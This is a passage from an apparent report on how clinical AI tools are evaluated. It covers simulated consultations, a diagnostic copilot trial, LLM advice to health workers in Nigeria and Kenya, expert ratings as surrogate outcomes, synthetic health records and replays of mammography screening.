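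That is useful feedback on a tool for evaluators, but it doesn't show how a triage nurse would work with the AI, because nobody had to clear an inbox. A nurse with 60 messages left at the end of a shift might send a draft she would have criticised in a demonstration. There was also only one triage nurse, so even if she had used the AI in her normal work, a problem affecting 10% of triage nurses would have had only a 10% chance of coming up.

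The participants also reasonably asked for more information about each patient so that they could judge the AI's output. Walkthroughs are meant to find such gaps early. The researchers noticed other faults while running the system. For example, it sometimes attributed a patient's message to a relative because the patient had mentioned a spouse. Gleason and colleagues state that they ran no formal accuracy study or randomised usability trial.

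### The right profession in a mock consultation

Recruiting people from the right profession largely ensures that they know what the intended providers know, but the test session may still leave out what makes their work difficult. O'Brien, Huckvale and colleagues (2026), in *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application*, tested software for palliative care in Australia. The clinician types or dictates a summary during a video call, and the patient can download it before the call ends. The paper describes no AI model, but an AI tool used during a call would raise many of the same questions.

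Seven clinicians each held a consultation with an actor who played a patient with incurable lung cancer. The average acceptance score was 74% among clinicians and 94% among actors. Clinicians rated ease of use at 82% but the expected benefit to their work at 60%.

The participants' behavior was more informative than the scores. One of the seven clinicians never used the software because it felt awkward to mute the call and type while the patient waited. Another ended the call before the actor had downloaded the summary, which the system then deleted. Writing and checking a summary typically took 2 to 7 minutes. One actor called the wait boring, but it could be much worse for a patient in pain.

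The researchers had planned to include first appointments but switched to follow-up visits because taking a history left clinicians little time for the software. The change made sense for testing the interface, but it removed a situation in which the software might fail in practice. Participants also had a researcher to guide them and technical support on standby, which a busy clinic may not be able to offer.

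A mock session can replace the AI as well as the patient. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for perfusionists, who run the heart–lung machine during surgery. Eight perfusionists took part in the project, and five tried the final prototype on an iPad. The prototype had no working AI, and surgeons and perfusionists on the research team had written its recommendations in advance.

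The five participants completed 84% of their 15 tasks, such as finding patient information or asking for the reasons behind a recommendation. They had the most trouble filtering the feed of events in the operating room and switching between modes. With five participants, testers have a 41% chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users, so they may have missed other problems.

The 84% measures whether perfusionists could operate the screen, not the quality of the decisions they would make with it. The sessions lasted about an hour, although perfusionists in earlier interviews had named fatigue from hours of watching monitors as the main cause of surgical errors. The experimenter also read out information that a perfusionist would normally have to gather from several monitors and colleagues. Seelam and colleagues say they did not assess how clinicians respond to uncertain or incorrect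 recommendations.

Responsibility is probably the hardest condition to recreate in a simulation. Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, asked 15 Swedish primary care physicians to examine a simulated patient with an app that checks skin lesions for melanoma. One physician wondered who would be responsible if the app cleared a lesion that later proved malignant, but nobody faced that responsibility in the simulation. The app scored 84.8 for usability, though a single consultation gave the physicians little chance to discover how often it was wrong. In earlier tests on images, it had missed 10% of melanomas and flagged 35% of harmless lesions.

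### An AI copilot in 260 consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a much larger test. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient played by GPT-4o. The cases came from a set of 40 chosen for their difficulty. For each consultation, a computer randomly selected whether the physician would see the copilot, which listened to the conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. Physicians saw the copilot in 140 consultations and worked without it in 120.

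At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family physicians judged them without knowing whether the copilot had been visible. At least one diagnosis was correct in 75% of consultations with the copilot and 65% without it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's first choice was correct in 56% of consultations with the copilot and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

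The comparison favours the copilot because the test compares it with physicians' unaided memory. Neither group could look anything up, whereas in a clinic physicians could check a guideline or ask a colleague. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, where cases are easier and physicians have more resources. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

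Physicians worked from home and were told to find a quiet place. Consultations averaged 364 seconds with the copilot and 329 without it. The extra 35 seconds matter little at home, but they would add about 18 minutes to a clinic day of 30 patients.

The benefit seemed concentrated among the physicians who did worst without help. The weakest quarter gained about 35 points, while the strongest quarter had no measurable gain. This resembles the result in endoscopy, and if the pattern is real, a test with the best available doctors could miss the benefit entirely. But the researchers used the same unassisted consultations to rank the physicians and as the baseline for their gains, so a physician who was merely unlucky without the copilot would land in the bottom group and then appear to improve with it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis.

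### Satisfaction and reliance on wrong advice

The physicians rated their satisfaction with the copilot at 4.46 out of 5. But its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where they could see it, and in 29 of those 51 (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

The copilot may have misled physicians less than 57% of the time, because they might have made some of the same mistakes without it. The copilot also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it, which gives an estimate of how often they made the same mistakes on their own. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the copilot's suggestion.

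| Copilot's suggestion | Visible to the physician | Hidden from the physician | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |

Most of the physicians' errors that matched the software's would therefore probably have happened anyway, since hard cases mislead both people and software. More worryingly, seeing a suggestion moved physicians towards it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If they had been good at telling the two apart, wrong suggestions would have swayed them much less than right ones.

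The study had too few wrong suggestions to establish overreliance or rule it out. After adjustment, the difference for wrong suggestions was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes given earlier, detecting a difference that large takes about 140 wrong suggestions in each group, and the study had about 50.

A satisfaction score can't fill this gap, because people who accept wrong advice usually don't know it is wrong. FDA notes that participants may make several errors and still have no complaints in the interview. Users' confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors either. When endoscopists in the study by Roser and colleagues changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, their average confidence rose from 2.80 to 3.77 on a scale from 0 to 9, although with 31 such changes the rise was not statistically significant.

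Stated intentions have a similar weakness, because even sincere ones may not predict what clinicians will do. One of the Swedish physicians expected to find it hard to dismiss a suspicious lesion even if the app called it benign, and the perfusionists said they would not want to rely on an AI without their own reasoning. But endoscopists who had been right at first abandoned their diagnosis in 20 of the 70 cases in which the AI then gave wrong advice.

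Testers can measure reliance directly by planting errors. They take mistakes that the system has made in earlier tests and insert them into otherwise normal output. They then randomly vary which cases come with right advice, wrong advice or none, and calculate

reliance = share who give the planted wrong answer when they see it − share who give the same answer without advice.

Random assignment matters because systems tend to fail on hard cases, where clinicians would make more mistakes anyway. Cusacovich and colleagues waited for errors to occur instead of planting them, and collected 98 only because the cases were so difficult.

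Waiting for errors to occur on their own works badly with a more accurate system. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and half of users follow its wrong advice. A participant who works through one case then has a 1% chance of following wrong advice, and the chance that at least one of 15 participants does so is 14%. If every participant instead receives one planted error, that chance rises to over 99.99%.

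A test with planted errors measures how often users go wrong when the advice is wrong. To estimate how often this would happen in practice, developers have to multiply that rate by the system's real error rate, which in this example gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. Most of the advice in the test should be right, since participants who notice several errors will start checking everything. People who know they are in a test may still be more careful than usual, or less careful because no patient can come to harm.

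Planted errors also need updating when the model changes, because a new algorithm can make different mistakes. Clinicians who had learned to catch the old ones may miss these, even if the interface is the same. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for industry, officials discuss software that detects lesions in the gut. If a company improves the algorithm but leaves the interface, users and labelling unchanged, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary about human factors. This rule covers only what the company submits and doesn't determine how much it should test.

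## Expert ratings in place of patient outcomes

Even when studies recruit real patients and the intended health workers, researchers often ask experts to rate the care plans instead of measuring patients' health. This usually involves two substitutions: an expert who reads the notes replaces a clinician who saw the patient, and the expert's rating replaces the patient's outcome. A study in Nigeria tested the first substitution, and a chain of clinics in Kenya has provided evidence on the second.

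### Two plans for every patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The users were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and sometimes run public clinics without a doctor.

At each visit, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM read the notes and sent back advice, and the health worker could then revise the plan. Neither version determined the patient's treatment. One of the clinic's physicians examined the patient from scratch and provided the care. The physician then rated both versions, usually that evening or the next day, without knowing which one came after the advice.

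The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Physicians saw these results only after treating the patient, but before rating the plans.

For the first few weeks, a software error meant that physicians always read the original plan first. The researchers therefore left those visits out when they analysed the ratings, which cover 450 patients.

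After receiving the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits and their diagnoses in 41%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of visits, although 10 of 18 later agreed that it sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

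The on-site physicians saw much less improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: a 4.0-point decrease to a 2.2-point increase). In 51% of cases they expected both plans to do equal harm, and in the rest they expected more harm from the original plan about as often as from the revised one. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed drug, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

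### The same 59 patients

The researchers then gave the notes of 59 patients to a panel of three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training. Two of them independently rated both plans for each patient. They had never met the patients, but they could read the on-site physician's notes and all the test results.

| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
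| Change after the LLM's advice | 15.8 points fewer | 3.6 points fewer |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | 7.2 to 24.4 points fewer | 13.0 points fewer to 5.8 more |
| Lead of the revised plan as the less harmful one | 25.4 points | −7.1 points |

The researchers chose patients whose original plan the on-site physicians had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans those physicians had rated very differently. This selection helps explain the 93%, and it means the figures don't estimate the average effect of the advice. The comparison between the on-site physicians and the academics is still fair, because both rated the same plans. Someone with only the academics' ratings would have concluded that the LLM clearly helped.

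The 12-point gap between 15.8 and 3.6 may not be significant, even though one result is significant and the other is not. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap from just below zero to 25 points. The last row of the table is stronger evidence of disagreement. The academics usually favoured the revised plan when they had a preference, while the on-site physicians leaned slightly towards the original, a gap of 32.5 points with an interval from about 6 to 59.

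When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's advice led health workers to change these patients' plans, and the academics gave more credit for the change than the on-site physicians did. The LLM had instructions to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but in the researchers' sample reply, it listed a reading of 163/107 first in its advice about a patient with a joint problem.

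The researchers offer two explanations. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them or solve the problem that had brought them in. Alternatively, the academics may have been better at judging future risks because they had more training. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms for years before it leads to a stroke, so a physician who focuses on the current complaint could undervalue treatment. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't follow the patients to see who took their tablets and whether their blood pressure fell.

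So the study shows that the choice of expert can change the conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the on-site physicians were right. It may also understate how much reviewers miss when they rely on notes, because the academics in Kano could consult a second clinician's notes, which most reviewers don't have. If a health worker never asks a coughing patient about weight loss and writes a sensible plan for a chest infection, a reviewer who has only those notes has no reason to object. A physician who asks about weight loss might suspect tuberculosis.

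### What the laboratory found

The laboratory results provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The table counts patients with a known result. A test is "unneeded" if the patient had no relevant symptoms or had a negative result.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Positives in the original plans' tests | 13 | 2 | 4 |
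| Positives in the revised plans' tests | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Positives in the on-site physicians' tests | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Unneeded tests in the original plans | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Unneeded tests in the revised plans | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Unneeded tests by the on-site physicians | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The LLM's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests and add others, but it hardly changed how many illnesses they would have found. They lost one malaria case because of a misunderstanding. The LLM had advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, and the health worker removed the test but kept the drug.

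Doctors often test to rule something out, so a negative result doesn't necessarily mean that ordering the test was a mistake. A urinary tract infection test costs about 50 cents, so doing 13 more unneeded tests for each additional infection found could be worthwhile.

The table also shows a weakness in using the on-site physicians as the standard. They ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary tract infection. If the LLM had led health workers to detect the other cases, their revised plans would have matched the physicians' plans less closely. Abaluck and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the physicians the extra test results before having them rate the plans.

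To find out why the advice had so little effect, the researchers had another LLM, GPT-5, break it into individual recommendations, about 3.8 per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the on-site physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they filtered the advice hardly better than chance. The physicians in the Madrid copilot study also had difficulty telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

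The poor quality of the health worker's notes explains only part of this. When the researchers gave the LLM the on-site physician's description of the patient instead, its advice about tests improved, but the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The second substitution, using expert ratings in place of patient outcomes, is easiest to examine at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

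*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. The researchers worked at Penda and at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and funded the study. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used it.

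The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. All 36 clinicians who had access to the tool and answered a survey thought it had improved their care.

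Patients' reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients, so Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

Patients' reports also have problems. Patients given medicines the panel judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers suspect that patients were happier when they got the drugs they expected. A tool that stopped clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics might therefore look worse on this measure.

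### How well graders agree

The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. For visits that two of them rated, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, despite training and worked examples. In Kano, kappa between the on-site and academic physicians was 0.03 to 0.06 for short-term harm, depending on which academic physician was compared, and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

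Random disagreement usually makes a benefit look smaller, not larger. Suppose raters catch a share s of the visits with real errors and correctly clear a share c of the others. If these shares are the same with and without the tool, then

observed difference = (s + c − 1) × true difference.

With s = 0.7 and c = 0.8, raters would see half of the true improvement, so rater noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall in errors at Penda.

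The problem is bigger if the tool changes how easy errors are to spot. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the group without AI. Suppose clinicians make errors in 50% of visits in both groups, and raters catch 70% of them in short notes but only 60% in longer, more polished ones. The raters would then report errors in 35% of visits without the tool and 30% with it, a 14% reduction, even though care had not changed. The bias could also go the other way, because raters may see a mistake in a fuller note that they would miss in a brief one.

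LLMs grade more consistently, but that does not remove this bias. Korom and colleagues had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits using the same instructions as the physicians. Kappa for whether the history contained an error was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, 0.31 between o3 and a physician, and 0.26 between two physicians. Yet GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors and o3's showed 19.1%, while the physicians' ratings showed 12.7%.

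The researchers suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, where a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fix whatever an LLM flags as a gap, so another LLM is likely to rate the result highly. They also suggest that LLMs could rate visits at scale if physicians checked a sample. This check would test whether the LLM's ratings match those of physicians who read the same notes, but not whether either set of ratings is right about the patient.

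An LLM can also rate plans much more harshly than a physician does. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the Nigerian plans, it found a risk of short-term harm in 96% of the original plans, while the on-site physicians found one in 52%. In both sets of ratings, the advice made no significant difference.

Judgements of safety vary too. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe output. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, also before the current version, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, a sample of 100 cases would have had only about a 0.03% chance of containing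 none. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but it seems more likely that the reviewers had different ideas of harm. The same panel judged that the tool's guidance on managing patients followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, so one panel's results could look excellent or worrying depending on the question.

### Better ratings without a clear change in outcomes

In their trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

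Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six family physicians then decided which reported events counted as failures. The physicians didn't know whether the clinician had used AI Consult. So expert opinion also helped determine the outcome in this trial, though the experts judged what had happened to the patient as well as the care.

The same physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%).

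Agweyu and colleagues regard the ratings as strong evidence that the tool improved care. One reason to doubt this is that clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians were partly rating text from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked specific decisions, which did not clearly improve. For example, 76% of patients with a high fever in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the control group, and clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so the researchers could have missed modest improvements.

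### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Slightly more treatments failed with AI Consult, but the trial's main result, which is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, favours the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This can make news coverage confusing. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", while the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

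Both can be true if patients in the AI group were more likely to attend clinics where treatment often fails. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
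| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The total is slightly worse with AI because three-quarters of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic reveals the benefit by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The real trial was similarly lopsided. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 in the control group and 1,088 in the AI group. Randomly assigning 103 clinicians can easily produce such imbalances, because each clinician brings about 90 patients from wherever they work. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failure rates for each clinic and group, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

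The adjusted figure deserves more weight because it was the trial's primary analysis and makes the fairer comparison. The result favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What the trial could detect

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, because its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

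They had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate would give an odds ratio of about 0.49, which lies outside the interval, so the trial is fairly good evidence against an effect that large. It was too small to detect a more modest one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

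patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. This is a slightly more precise version of the rule of thumb given earlier. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800.

To account for similar results among patients of the same clinician, Agweyu and colleagues used a design effect of 1.5, which raises the requirement to about 16,200 patients per group. If 10% of patients drop out, the trial would have to enrol about 36,000 people, nearly four times as many as it did.

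Only 17 control patients (0.37%) and 14 patients in the AI group died or were hospitalized. Detecting a 23% fall from the control rate would take about 143,000 patients in total, before adjusting for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, about 139,000.

A benefit too small for the trial to detect could still be worth having. Suppose AI Consult prevents treatment errors in 7.2% of visits, as the 2025 ratings suggest, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure. The tool would then prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's confidence interval. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would have roughly 1,400 fewer failures a year. The LLM costs about 4 cents per patient, or $11 per failure prevented, not counting staff time and software. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and nobody can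 justify the calculation without knowing how rated errors relate to patients' health.

### When a rating can stand in for health

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly with laboratory measurements and scans as the surrogate outcomes. It isn't enough for a surrogate to be associated with the real outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Patients who had more of these rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved the drug because it reduced the irregular rhythms. Later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

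In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. According to *Informed decision‐making*, he required that a test for any effect of treatment on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the real outcome, the central condition is roughly

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. For AI Consult, this would mean that patients whose care got the same rating had the same chance of recovery, whether or not the clinician used the tool. Copied text could break this condition, because a good plan that the clinician copied from GPT-4o but didn't carry out would get the same rating as one the clinician did carry out.

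Researchers usually turn Prentice's definition into four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis. The table applies them to AI Consult.

| Condition | Evidence from AI Consult |
| --- | --- |
| The treatment improves the real outcome | Not established |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | Yes, in both studies |
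| The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated | The trial report gives no such analysis |
| The treatment has no significant effect on the real outcome after adjustment for the surrogate | Not testable, because there is no established effect to explain |

The method is awkward to use because the first condition requires researchers to have already shown that the treatment works. The fourth relies on finding no significant difference, which can happen by chance in a small study. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

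Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 visits, which would allow others to test the third condition. The test would be weak because, at the trial's overall failure rate, those visits would include only about 42 treatment failures.

A correlation between expert ratings and patient outcomes could also mislead. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that help identify when a surrogate might mislead, and all three raise concerns about using expert ratings of care as a surrogate.

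VanderWeele asks whether the treatment might harm patients in some way that bypasses the surrogate. Visits in the 2025 study took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Longer visits could mean longer queues, and a rating of the notes would not include the patient who gave up and went home. (In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.)

Something else could also explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome. For example, skilled clinicians probably write better notes and have patients who recover more often. A tool that improved only the notes would then raise the ratings without helping anyone recover.

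A surrogate can also mislead if the treatment improves it mainly in people whose health doesn't depend on it. This may be the most serious concern in primary care, where many patients have colds and other illnesses that pass on their own. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's statement that better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many patients need little care. If AI Consult mostly improves plans for people who would have recovered anyway, average ratings could rise a lot while failures hardly change.

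*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological reason for a link between the surrogate and the real outcome, and the next is a correlation between the two among individual patients. The strongest comes from many randomised trials that measured both, and shows that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on patients' health.

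For rated care plans, this would mean plotting each AI tool's effect on ratings against its effect on outcomes. If the points fell close to an upward line, developers could use ratings to predict a new tool's benefit, at least for similar tools and patients. Penda's two studies would add two points for the same tool, both with higher ratings and uncertain effects on outcomes. The Nigerian study can't add a point because the on-site physicians treated every patient.

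Collecting more points would be easier where bad outcomes are common. If 10% of patients had treatment failure instead of 2%, detecting a one-quarter reduction would take about 2,000 patients per group instead of 10,800, before any allowance for clustering. Researchers in Taiwan have already measured deaths directly in an AI trial. Topol reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that they randomly assigned nearly 16,000 patients at two hospitals to usual care or to care in which the physician received AI alerts about the patient's electrocardiogram, and found 17% fewer deaths within 90 days in the alert group.

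## Synthetic records, recorded data and computer models of the body

Developers can test an AI system that reads records, scans or glucose levels without recruiting anyone. They can generate artificial patients from statistics, run the system on archived cases, or use equations to calculate how a body would respond.

### Artificial health records

Synthea, a free and widely used generator, builds synthetic patients from rules. It creates a population that matches a region's census figures, then runs each person through disease modules, which are flow charts with a probability on each branch. In the ear infection module, a child's chance of infection depends on age. An infected child visits a clinic and has a set chance of leaving with an antibiotic or a painkiller. Synthea writes these events into a record that looks like one from a hospital. It uses no real patient records, so it doesn't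 put anyone's privacy at risk.

Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, compared about 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts with published figures on the quality of care:

| Measure | Synthetic residents | Massachusetts | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to date with bowel cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
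| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Synthea came close to the national screening rate, although the paper's abstract gives a lower synthetic figure, 63%. It did much worse on outcomes after treatment. None of the 207 synthetic residents who had a joint replaced had complications. Even in a group that small, the chance of this would be only about 0.2% at the real complication rate. The likelier explanation is that the software barely modelled complications. Of the eight complications that the measure counts, Chen and colleagues found a code for only pneumonia.

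In a test on these records, a warning system for surgical complications that never gave a warning would be right every time. The records could also make a useful model look worthless. Suppose a model detects 80% of the lung patients who will die within 30 days and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At the real Massachusetts death rate, 38% of its warnings would be correct, compared with only 5% at the synthetic rate.

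Synthea's rules mostly follow clinical guidelines, which describe what should happen. Chen and colleagues want generators to include the ways clinicians depart from those guidelines. Later versions of Synthea may have fixed the faults in the table, but a test on synthetic records can only reveal patterns that someone built into the generator.

Learned generators avoid some of this work. Instead of following written rules, they fit a statistical model to real records and draw new patients from it, so they can pick up habits that no guideline mentions. But they may miss rare patterns. One way to see why is to let δ be the largest difference between the real and synthetic data in the probability of any event. For any AI model,

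|accuracy on real records − accuracy on synthetic records| ≤ δ.

If the generator leaves out an emergency that affects 0.5% of patients and reproduces everyone else correctly, δ is 0.005. Missing every one of those emergencies would lower a model's accuracy on real records by at most half a percentage point, and the synthetic test would contain no case that could reveal the problem. Generators designed to protect privacy may also blur rare patients, because an unusual combination of facts can identify someone.

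*Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* repeated five observational studies on data synthesised from the original records, to test how closely the results matched the original ones. Each synthetic dataset was generated 1,000 times to see how much the results varied. According to the 2023 review *Synthetic data in health care*, the synthetic results were generally close to the real ones, and tended to be closer when there were many patients relative to the number of variables.

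This is encouraging for medical researchers, but it doesn't show that synthetic records are valid for testing an AI model. A study may use ten variables chosen in advance, while a model can rely on any detail in the record, including the order in which a nurse entered the vital signs. A direct check would be to run the same finished model on the real and synthetic records and compare its scores, especially for rare conditions. The review found no agreed standard for validating synthetic data.

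### Replaying old mammograms

Archived cases contain patterns that nobody thought to program into a simulation. In a retrospective replay, researchers run an AI system on old cases and calculate what would have happened if a clinic had used it. Breast screening suits this method because programmes keep the images, the radiologists' decisions and a record of who later developed cancer.

Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) replayed screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Their sample had 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women. Only about 0.7% of women develop cancer in each screening interval, so the researchers weighted the healthy women more heavily. On those figures, each healthy woman counted as about 11.

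In the first simulation, the AI cleared the women with the lowest risk scores, so that no radiologist would read their mammograms. If it had cleared 60% of women, it would have missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. At 70% it would have missed 0.3% of them (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 4.3%), and at 80% it would have missed 2.6%.

The researchers then looked at women whom the radiologists had cleared. Offering a more sensitive examination to the 5% with the highest AI scores could have led to earlier diagnosis of 53 of 200 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and 121 of 347 cancers found at the next round.

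The estimate of missed cancers needs few assumptions, because the researchers know which women the AI would have cleared and which of them had cancer. The estimate of extra cancers found also assumes that the women would have attended the extra examination and that the tumours were already visible. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) describes a Dutch trial in women with extremely dense breasts, in which an invitation to an MRI scan halved interval cancers. Among women who had the scan, the reduction was over 80%. If an invitation had the same effect on the 53 interval cancers in the Swedish replay, it would prevent about 26 of them.

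### What the prospective trials tested

Two later Swedish studies used AI in working screening programmes, but with more cautious designs. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI each independently read the mammograms of more than 55,000 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The AI replaced one reader, so a radiologist still read every mammogram.

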